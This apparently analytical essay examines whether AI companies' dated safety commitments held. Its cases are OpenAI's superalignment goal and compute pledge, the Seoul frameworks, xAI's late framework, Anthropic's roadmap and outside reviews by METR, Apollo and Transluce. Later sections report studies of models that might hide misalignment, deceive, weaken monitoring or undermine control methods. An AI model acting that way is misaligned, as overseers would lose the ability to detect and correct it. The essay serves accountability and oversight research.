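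Pachocki's essay keeps most of the substance of Leike's promise, ten months early, but leaves out the part about the goal. If a deadline is meant to make the problem visible, this omission arguably matters little, because Pachocki tells the public more clearly than most executives would that alignment is unsolved and that current methods are getting harder to check. The omission matters more if a deadline is meant to hold a company to account, because people who know how far OpenAI fell short of its last estimate can judge how much to trust its next one.

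### What difference the date made

The goal had a dedicated team for less than a quarter of the four years, and after the team disbanded in May 2024, people at OpenAI stopped talking about it. If the deadline had been binding, the company would presumably have responded, for example by naming a new person to lead the effort or saying that four years was no longer realistic.

The team could have been disbanded even if everyone involved was sincere. In an online discussion under *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, one commenter called the whole effort safety-washing. Another thought it more likely that OpenAI contained factions with different priorities. In this account, the faction around Sutskever and Leike wanted the Superalignment team, while the one around Altman wanted it too, saw some public relations benefit in it or put up with it. Sutskever and Leike's faction lost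 most of its power after the failed attempt to remove Altman, the commenter added. The first commenter replied that the difference hardly mattered if Altman's faction could drive out the other and then curtail its work.

Whether the factional account is right matters a little for outsiders. If it is, they could have spoken to Leike in 2023, correctly concluded that he was sincere, and still been wrong about what OpenAI would do. They would have needed to ask who else at the company would mind if the goal lapsed.

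The best evidence that the deadline helped is how quickly people noticed that the plan had ended early. When the team's leaders resigned, James Campbell joked on Twitter that the team must have solved superalignment in ten months instead of the planned four years. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that OpenAI would announce a solution by the end of June 2027 fell by two percentage points in a week, to 3%. On 5 July 2024, the first anniversary of the launch, Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) reported that the plan "didn't even last a year". That article would have been much harder to write if the team had only promised to work on alignment, without setting a deadline.

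Most of the criticism, however, did not refer to the four-year goal. Goldman and Kahn reported the resignations and the end of the team without mentioning it, and so did The Decoder. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024), one of the most thorough cases against the company, also left it out. Salib argued that a company which had regarded its work as a threat to humanity's existence only ten months earlier was wildly irresponsible to disband the team working on that threat, no matter how much it had learned since. This argument depends on when the team started and on what OpenAI said about the danger, so it would be just as strong if OpenAI had never set a deadline.

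The four-year deadline also seems to have put little pressure on OpenAI's leaders. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) attributes Altman and Brockman's weekend statement to Leike's criticism. Leike, a respected researcher, had resigned and publicly said the company was neglecting safety, which was embarrassing regardless of any deadline he had been working to.

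The date helped some people describe what had happened, but OpenAI would have been in trouble even without it. The promise of computing power mattered more, and both Salib and the former insiders who spoke to reporters cited it. They knew whether the team had received its computing power, but couldn't have known whether OpenAI would have solved alignment by 2027.

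## How the computing pledge was reinterpreted and new dates took over

The computing pledge should have been the easiest part of OpenAI's 2023 announcement to check, because a company can count its chips, while nobody knows how to measure what fraction of the alignment problem it has solved. Yet by the summer of 2024, OpenAI said it was keeping the pledge, and people familiar with the Superalignment team's work said it wasn't. They could disagree because OpenAI had never explained how it would count the promised 20%, and because it had started to describe the purpose of the computing power differently.

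### What the team received

Four days after Leike explained his resignation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen sources who told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

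The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share, had no part in directing the team after that. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If that is right, the attempt to remove Altman may have mattered less than it seems, and OpenAI may never have budgeted for the pledge.

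The sources all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or equity, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Still, six people agreed on the main point and Leike had publicly made the same complaint, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the team got much less than it expected. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise because, according to one source, it never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20%.

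### Three ways to count 20%

The source told Kahn that OpenAI might have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year for four years, or perhaps 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. To compare these possibilities, we can treat the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 as 100 units a year.

| What OpenAI might have meant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
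|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

The most generous version provides four times as much computing in total as each of the others, and ten times as much as the back-loaded version in the first year. If OpenAI's records had shown in July 2024 that it had used exactly 2 units on the problem, it would have been 18 units behind on a promise of 20% each year, 3 units behind on a promise of 5%, and on schedule if it had planned to use most of the total at the end. So even an outsider with full access to those records could not have proved a breach in the first year.

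A breach would also have been hard to prove much later, because OpenAI's computing power has grown a great deal since 2023, while the pledge is a share of a fixed amount. If the company had ten times as much computing power by 2027 (an invented figure), it could use 20 units in about a week and 80 in about a month. It could do almost nothing toward the pledge until June 2027 and still technically keep it.

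OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to spend most of the computing power late, because running an automated alignment researcher at enormous scale would need far more chips than building one. If OpenAI had announced in 2023 that it would spend 2 units a year and then 14, the schedule would have been sensible. But the sources described managers refusing requests for experiments that the team wanted to run at the time. A shortage in the early years could also delay the automated researcher, leaving nothing to run on the chips set aside for later.

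The wording also confused journalists. OpenAI promised 20% of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds as though future purchases might count. OpenAI could have prevented most of this confusion by publishing the total and the amount it planned to use each year.

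### From superintelligence alignment to AI safety

On 22 July 2024, a little over a year into the pledge, five U.S. senators sent Altman twelve questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. Citing the 2023 announcement and Fortune's article, they first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating.

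The senators could ask this only because OpenAI had named a number. They also asked about OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House, but only requested documentation of how it planned to meet them. A company can answer that request with a long document, but it is much harder to answer a question about 20% without saying yes or giving another figure. None of the twelve questions was about the four-year goal, even though the announcement the senators cited contains it. Asking whether OpenAI was on course to solve alignment would probably have produced a less useful answer.

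The senators' summary of the pledge was inaccurate, however. It referred to AI safety, which covers much more than superintelligence alignment, and this made the pledge easier to keep. But leaving out the July 2023 cut-off made it harder to keep, because 20% of all the computing power OpenAI owns is more than 20% of what it had secured by then.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reported that the company would continue to uphold its promise. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to apply to safety efforts across the company, not just to a specific team. Altman repeated the point on X the next day, in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Safety Updates*. The terms had changed with each retelling:

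| Version | Share of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20% of what it had "secured to date" | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Senators' question, 22 July 2024 | 20% of OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply, 31 July 2024 | At least 20% of what it "had secured" | AI safety | "A multi-year period" |
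| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

OpenAI had a good case that the pledge was never for one team. In 2023 it wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", and Leike told Wiblin that another team might end up using much of the computing power. So the Superalignment team's small budget doesn't prove on its own that OpenAI broke the pledge. But it's understandable that readers thought the computing power was for that team, because the announcement opens by introducing both in the same sentence.

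The change of purpose is harder to defend. OpenAI had pledged the computing power to superintelligence alignment, and described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT, misuse, bias and other problems. Much of that existing work would count under Altman's wording, "safety efforts across the entire company". Suppose OpenAI was already using 15 of its 100 units of computing power on the safety of its products. Those 15 units wouldn't count under the 2023 wording, so it would need 20 more for superintelligence alignment. Under Altman's wording, it would need only 5 more, and could use them all on the safety of ChatGPT.

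On the day of Altman's post, an X user proposed a correction, which is preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024). The user wrote that the original pledge was for the superalignment effort led by Sutskever and Leike, and that the team never got what OpenAI had promised. The user was right about the pledge's purpose, although OpenAI had never said that only that team could use the computing power.

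Some of these changes have an innocent explanation, since the senators had asked about AI safety and Kwon answered in their terms. But Kwon restored "had secured", which made the pledge smaller than the senators' version, and didn't restore "superintelligence alignment", which would have made it more demanding. Altman's post then left out "secured" again, so its literal wording committed OpenAI to more than the 2023 pledge had. The changes therefore didn't all favour the company.

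The period changed too. The original four years from July 2023 would end in July 2027, but "a multi-year period" has no fixed end. Under the new wording, if someone asks in July 2027 how much OpenAI has spent, the company could answer that the period hasn't finished. This makes the pledge a fairly clear example of a redefined deadline, and arguably a partly dropped one.

News reports made the changes hard to notice. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* said Altman had reaffirmed the company's pledge, and mentioned Leike's claim that OpenAI hadn't kept it. Readers would naturally have assumed that the two men disagreed about how much computing power OpenAI had provided, and couldn't have told that the promise itself had changed. Kwon's answer on the pledge also gave no figure for how much OpenAI had used so far. The senators' request for a percentage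 no longer applied once the company had answered yes.

### New dates for automating research

The next dates OpenAI gave the public were for a different goal, automating AI research. On a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as calling this the "core thrust of our research program".

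Pachocki described the intern as a system that would greatly speed up human researchers, and its successor as a fully autonomous one that could run research projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, similarly described an AI that can handle entire research projects. OpenAI acknowledged on the livestream that "we may be completely wrong" about these dates, as quoted in *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*.

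OpenAI didn't say in October 2025 exactly what an intern would have to do. Altman wrote that it would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI, but this describes its resources rather than its abilities. In March 2026, Pachocki told Heaven (2026) that OpenAI was looking for a system to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days. Heaven's article, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, describes the intern as able to take on a small number of specific research problems "by itself".

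OpenAI reached the goal on time. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, required "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pachocki had used the same few-day measure six months earlier, so OpenAI didn't invent it to fit the result. "Under human direction" reasonably describes how interns work, though it sounds less independent than "by itself", which was Heaven's phrase. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had already told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

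The report also gives figures on how research at OpenAI has changed. Before June 2026, the company's agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 workdays for each human one. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, so a minority of heavy users may account for much of the agents' work. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had grown too. Agents had become so good at fixing problems with research infrastructure that one team stopped holding office hours for colleagues who needed help.

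These are signs of a big change in how OpenAI works, but they don't translate directly into faster progress. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI similarly says that as agents take over the tasks that are easiest to automate, the remaining tasks take up more of people's time and limit the overall pace.

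### What is due in March 2028

The wording of the 2028 goal has changed more than that of the intern goal. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its own researchers. A few months earlier, the goal had been a fully autonomous researcher. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* concluded that the company was backing away from that earlier goal.

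That seems right about the June wording, which is much easier to satisfy. If the fraction means a share of working time, agents were already supplying about three-quarters of it by mid-August, 19 months before the deadline. OpenAI hasn't claimed to have met the goal this way, and working time would be a poor measure of research, but "a significant fraction" is vague enough to allow that reading. In September, OpenAI again promised "an automated AI researcher", this time one that can work under human supervision. Kahn's report on that announcement described a system that could set its own research questions and need less human input.

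OpenAI may have had good reasons to soften the goal. Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should continue to decide what is worth doing. Anyone who worries about recursive self-improvement should welcome it if OpenAI becomes less eager to take people out of the process. It would be perverse to hold the company to full autonomy just because it once set a date for it. The four-year goal of solving alignment doesn't raise this problem, since hardly anyone would object to OpenAI achieving it in full.

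### OpenAI as its own examiner

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observed that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published its own assessment. Nobody else could have taken the measurements, because only OpenAI can see what its researchers ask agents to do. OpenAI was also open about unflattering results, such as how often people had to step in.

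The intern goal is a poor yardstick, even if OpenAI judged the result correctly, because nobody else could have worked out the answer first. A journalist in August 2026 who wanted to know whether OpenAI had built an intern would have known roughly how long the tasks should be, but not how many kinds of task the system had to manage, how often it had to succeed or how much help it could have. If OpenAI had announced in September that it needed another six months, the journalist would have had no basis for disputing that.

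Small measurement decisions can also matter a lot. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 75%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The exclusion probably makes little difference to OpenAI's finding that success rates rose over the year, as long as it treated every month the same way. It would matter much more if the goal were to reach a particular rate by a particular date.

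The four-year goal was vaguer about what OpenAI had to achieve, but it was the better yardstick in one respect, because OpenAI had written that a solution must convince the machine learning and safety community. The intern only had to satisfy OpenAI's own measurements. A company can reasonably judge whether a tool is useful to its staff, and if it is wrong, it will find out when the tool doesn't help. Letting a company be the only judge of whether a superintelligence is safe is much more dangerous.

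OpenAI could still make the 2028 goal easier for others to judge by saying which parts of a research project the system must do unaided and what proportion of attempts must succeed. OpenAI says it wants shared standards for measuring this kind of progress, and thinks AI companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

### A date for the tool and none for alignment

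In 2023, OpenAI set a date for solving alignment but was vague about when superintelligence would arrive. It now has two deadlines for an automated researcher and none for alignment, so it could meet both without getting any closer to solving alignment. In the same report that described its success with the intern, OpenAI admitted that it doesn't know how to reach aligned, full recursive self-improvement safely.

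The new dates are for a different achievement, so they aren't simply a reset of the four-year goal, but they have replaced it in public discussion. Engadget's article on the intern compares the result with what Altman said in October 2025 and doesn't mention July 2023. Kahn, who broke the story about the computing pledge, mentions neither the pledge nor the four-year goal in his article on the September announcement. That was a fair choice for a news story about something else, but readers saw OpenAI meeting a deadline with no reminder of the more important one due ten months later.

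OpenAI would answer that the two goals are closely connected. It argues that an automated AI researcher can also do safety or alignment research, and says this is part of the reason for building one. Altman and Pachocki say alignment is itself a hard research problem, and they don't think OpenAI can make enough progress on it without AI systems that can test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives.

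Leike made much the same argument in 2023, and Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers have since given it some support. But automated researchers also speed up the work of making AI more capable. Suppose OpenAI does nine units of capabilities research for every unit of alignment research, and its next model takes 90 units of capabilities research to build. The company will have done 10 units of alignment research by the time the model is ready. If automated researchers make both kinds of research ten times faster, the model will arrive ten times sooner, and OpenAI will still have done only 10 units of alignment research.

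For automation to put alignment ahead of capabilities, OpenAI has to either give alignment a larger share of the automated researchers' time or slow down capabilities research while alignment catches up. (Alignment would also gain if automation happened to suit it better, but OpenAI says it can't assume that alignment and safety will even keep pace.) The computing pledge was a promise about this kind of share, which matters more once a company can turn chips directly into research.

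OpenAI has shown that it is willing to slow down. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Most of the experiments it still ran on its most advanced models, the Astra class, tested safety and security improvements. On 7 August, it found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure systems. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but use on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that when new controls free up computing power, researchers will find other uses for it. Unless a company decides otherwise, some of those uses will be capabilities research on a different model.

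These figures also show that OpenAI can track its computing power to a tenth of a percentage point for one class of model in one week. Alignment research would be harder to count, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful, and someone would have to decide how to classify it. The September report doesn't include a figure for how much of the 20% OpenAI has used, but the company sets computing budgets every quarter, so it could publish at least a rough one.

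## Whether narrower safety deadlines with outside checks hold better

OpenAI's four-year goal had a date, but it also required an enormous scientific result, and the company appointed nobody to check it. Any of these could explain why OpenAI stopped mentioning the goal. If dates are the problem, companies should have stopped mentioning their other AI safety deadlines too. If the problem was the size of the goal or the lack of a checker, companies should have done better with deadlines for smaller goals that outsiders could check.

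### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, had made voluntary safety commitments. Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) says a company's framework has to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company will keep its models below them, and describe what it will do if it can't. In the extreme case, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

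A promise to publish a safety framework is among the easiest safety promises to check, because anyone can look for the document on the company's website. The text doesn't make anyone responsible for checking, but METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, kept a public list. By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then. Ten of the original 16 had one, counting a draft from xAI. Of the other six, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices, and Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing.

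The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the companies more strictly. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that most of the 16 had not lived up to every component of the promise, and it named Meta, Mistral and xAI. Meta appears on METR's list because it had published a framework. METR was recording which documents existed, while The Midas Project was comparing companies' conduct with the Seoul text. A company can therefore meet even a narrow deadline by publishing a document without doing everything it promised. Around the start of the summit, a participant in an online discussion had said that some of the new policies seemed to let a company set aside its own limits if competitors were behaving worse. The participant doubted that such a policy fulfilled a commitment at all.

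The deadline didn't prompt every framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. But several appeared in the week of the Paris summit, so the deadline probably made some difference.

Companies that published nothing faced little beyond criticism, because the commitments were voluntary and included no penalty. But the trackers did record the lapses. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites The Midas Project's tracker in its account of the deadline.

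### xAI's second date

xAI published its draft on the day the Paris summit opened. In it, xAI (2025) said that it expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development", so the draft covered no model that the company had built or was building. xAI also planned to release an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May 2025.

xAI missed a modest deadline that required it only to finish its safety framework, a single document, with nothing outside its control standing in the way. The Midas Project pointed this out, and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported it four days after the deadline. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI released the model without them in July, when the framework was still overdue. xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days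 late.

The document does include some specific limits. xAI set a limit of fewer than 1 answer in 20 to restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. The MASK limit is very weak, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, but anyone can see that it is weak, and other researchers can run the test themselves.

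Other claims in the framework are harder to check. xAI wrote that its security was good enough to keep motivated non-state attackers from stealing critical information about its models. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that, a week later, Musk said an engineer had downloaded the company's entire code repository. Outsiders got evidence about xAI's security only because something had apparently gone wrong.

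The Midas Project noticed almost at once that xAI had missed its date, which nobody could have done with the unpublished milestones behind the four-year goal. But xAI took another three months to finish and launched a major model in the meantime, so the criticism evidently wasn't enough to make it hurry. By the end of 2025, California's new law on transparency in frontier AI had given the company a legal reason to publish, and on 30 December xAI updated its framework and stated that it complied with the law.

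Publishing a framework is also easier than following one. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how, in 2026, Google updated its Deep Think system and referred to safety evaluations of an earlier model. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which suggested that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google said additional evaluations had confirmed the system was safe to launch. Google met the Seoul deadline by having a framework in time for Paris, but that doesn't settle whether it followed the framework when it updated Deep Think.

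### Amodei's goal for interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal is much narrower than aligning superintelligence but much broader than publishing a document.

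Amodei's goal is also hard to judge, because knowing whether a method detects most problems requires a count of all of them, including those nobody has found. The date is ambiguous too. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic had less than four weeks left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, but more than a year if it means by the end of 2027. The deadline hasn't passed on either reading, and Amodei named nobody to decide the result when it does.

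In the same essay, Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a true "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. This is compatible with the 2027 goal, because detecting most problems in current models is easier than building a reliable scanner for future ones. But if Anthropic falls short in 2027, it could present the result as good progress towards a scanner in the 2030s.

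Amodei described an experiment that could have made the goal easier to check. One team deliberately put a flaw into a model, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Anthropic could have promised, to use invented numbers, that by the end of 2026 its tools would find 40 of 50 flaws planted by an outside group. As with OpenAI's adversarial testing, a good score wouldn't prove that the tools detect most real problems, but a bad one would show that they don't.

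Anthropic has since made interpretability a regular part of its safety testing, and in October 2026 it reported that all its recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include evidence from these methods. But when it set a dated alignment goal in February 2026, it asked only that interpretability add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". A tool that revealed one extra problem in ten could meet that standard while missing most of the others. Anthropic didn't present this as a replacement for Amodei's more ambitious goal, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that goal still stands.

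### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic set the alignment goal, along with several others, on 19 February 2026 in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It logs every change to the roadmap and keeps the original wording in *Previous goals*, so outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it later reported. OpenAI offered nothing like this for its four-year goal.

Some of the goals were small, such as an internal report on retaining customers' data, which Anthropic planned to write by 1 April and finished on 29 March. It also met a difficult research goal almost three months early. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the filters that stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Its goal was to have an automated method by 1 January 2027 that could find them at least as well as all those people together. It tested the method on eight questions with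 each of three generations of filters. The method matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations, and took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the human contests. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had said in advance what it would compare.

The company reset one deadline publicly, so anyone who disagrees with the delay can see the old date, the new one and the reason. It had promised to work out by 15 May what running its research under extreme security would require. Ten days before that, it moved the date to 30 September because, it said, it wanted to put the resources into more urgent security work. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, although it hadn't focused on physical security.

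Anthropic also redefined part of its alignment goal, due on 1 October. That part covered Claude's Constitution, a document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic originally promised to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it changed the deadline to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the updated text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it loosened the promise because deployment could come considerably later than the internal update.

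Anthropic retired its alignment goal on 19 October, 18 days after it was due. The company had kept the public Constitution up to date, made interpretability part of its assessments, and tested its arguments about alignment on deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the Constitution because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may be a good reason to stop, but Anthropic had described the check as part of the goal, and no one outside the company is required to judge whether dropping it was reasonable.

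Anthropic said it would think more about which goals are most effective for alignment. Until it decides, the roadmap has target dates for security, misuse safeguards and policy, but none for alignment apart from the 90-day rule.

Anthropic mostly grades its own progress. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, including changes to the roadmap and any goals it missed. The last report came out in August, so the next is due by about February 2027 and should discuss the retired alignment goal. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it both covers models above a high threshold for automating AI research and omits important information from the public version, or if the trust that oversees Anthropic asks for a review. The company also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but this covers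 procedures, not outcomes.

### What the comparison supports

| Deadline | What was due | Who could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, February 2025 | A published safety framework | Anyone, and two groups did | 10 of the first 16 companies published one, including a draft |
| xAI, May 2025 | An updated version of its draft | Anyone, and a watchdog did | Published 102 days late |
| Anthropic's filter testing, January 2027 | An automated method as good as its human testers | Anthropic | Finished in October 2026 |
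| Anthropic's alignment goal, October 2026 | Checks on training and thorough alignment assessments | Mostly Anthropic | Partly met, then retired |
| Amodei's goal, "by 2027" | Interpretability that detects most problems | Nobody named | Term not over |
| OpenAI's four-year goal, July 2027 | A solution to superintelligence alignment | Nobody named | Unmentioned since the team disbanded |

All six had dates, and companies delivered something substantial on several of them, so a date alone doesn't explain what happened to the four-year goal. The size of the goal explains it better. Companies mostly produced the documents and tools they could describe in advance, though sometimes late. They did less well on goals that depended on words such as "thoroughly" or "most", or left it unclear whether they had met them.

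Six deadlines chosen because they are well documented can't prove that narrower deadlines with outside checks hold better. The narrow goals also lasted only six weeks to 11 months, so fewer people had time to leave or change their minds. Companies also had more control over the narrow goals.

Anthropic's two research goals are slightly fairer to compare, because the company set both on the same day and judged both itself. It was early in meeting the filter goal, which had a clear test, but it retired the alignment goal, which didn't have one. Alignment is harder to test than filters, though, which may be why that goal lacked a clear test.

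There is less evidence that outside checks make companies punctual. xAI was more than three months late even though a watchdog was following its deadline, while Anthropic finished its filter testing early without an outside examiner. The companies are too different for this to show that checking is useless. Outside tracking did make xAI's lapse obvious, whereas readers have to weigh Anthropic's own explanation to judge whether its alignment goal failed.

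### What reviewers can find out

Someone with access to a company's private evidence could check more than whether a document exists. Anthropic let METR try this in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It based this on several claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment.

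Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

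A deadline couldn't have revealed why the risk stayed low. Suppose Anthropic had promised in 2025 to keep the risk low through July 2026. It could have truthfully reported success, and outsiders would probably have credited its alignment work. METR's review suggests that the risk stayed low largely because of the models' limitations, which will disappear as the models improve.

The review has the opposite weakness. It covers models from July but was published three months later, and readers can't use it to judge whether better safeguards will be ready before more capable models are, which requires a schedule. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, but its goal for hardening its internal systems against theft and tampering isn't due until 1 July 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time such AI exists, but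 this one could come months too late. Outsiders can see this risk by comparing the two published dates.

Reviews and dates also work together. Readers could compare successive reviews to see whether the evidence is improving, and a reviewer could check whether a company really met a dated goal. For Anthropic's alignment goal, METR could have said whether the tests on misaligned models were thorough enough.

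Outside reviewers can also disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed its own thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company that assesses itself has an incentive to decide uncertain cases like this in its own favor.

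### Who controls what reviewers publish

For the October review, METR worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. That is reassuring about the October review, but people reading future reviews can't know how many others a company has vetoed unless someone is free to tell them.

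METR's terms then improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's and could not veto their reports. It kept the power to require redactions, and METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, tell readers that redactions existed and describe which important evidence was missing.

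So METR published everything when it had little access and the company had a veto, but had to leave out most of its best evidence when it had much more access and the company had no veto. Reviewers who see more of a company's secrets have more to leave out. The public gets a better-informed opinion but is less able to check it, so it has to trust METR's judgement. METR stressed that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

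OpenAI began something similar on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. It has also set rules for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

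Apollo Research had argued for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have often tested only the finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests on the finished model couldn't have caught it. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and reviewers can't discover such risks by questioning the model.

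Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align or control them, or to align their successors. They will examine training, evaluations and use inside the company, and check whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. If reviewers never saw the training data, for instance, readers who know this won't take their silence about it as a sign that they found no problems.

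Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter and narrower project, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks assessing whether OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This check is useful because, if those evaluations are poor, OpenAI could meet an alignment deadline on paper by passing tests that miss the problem.

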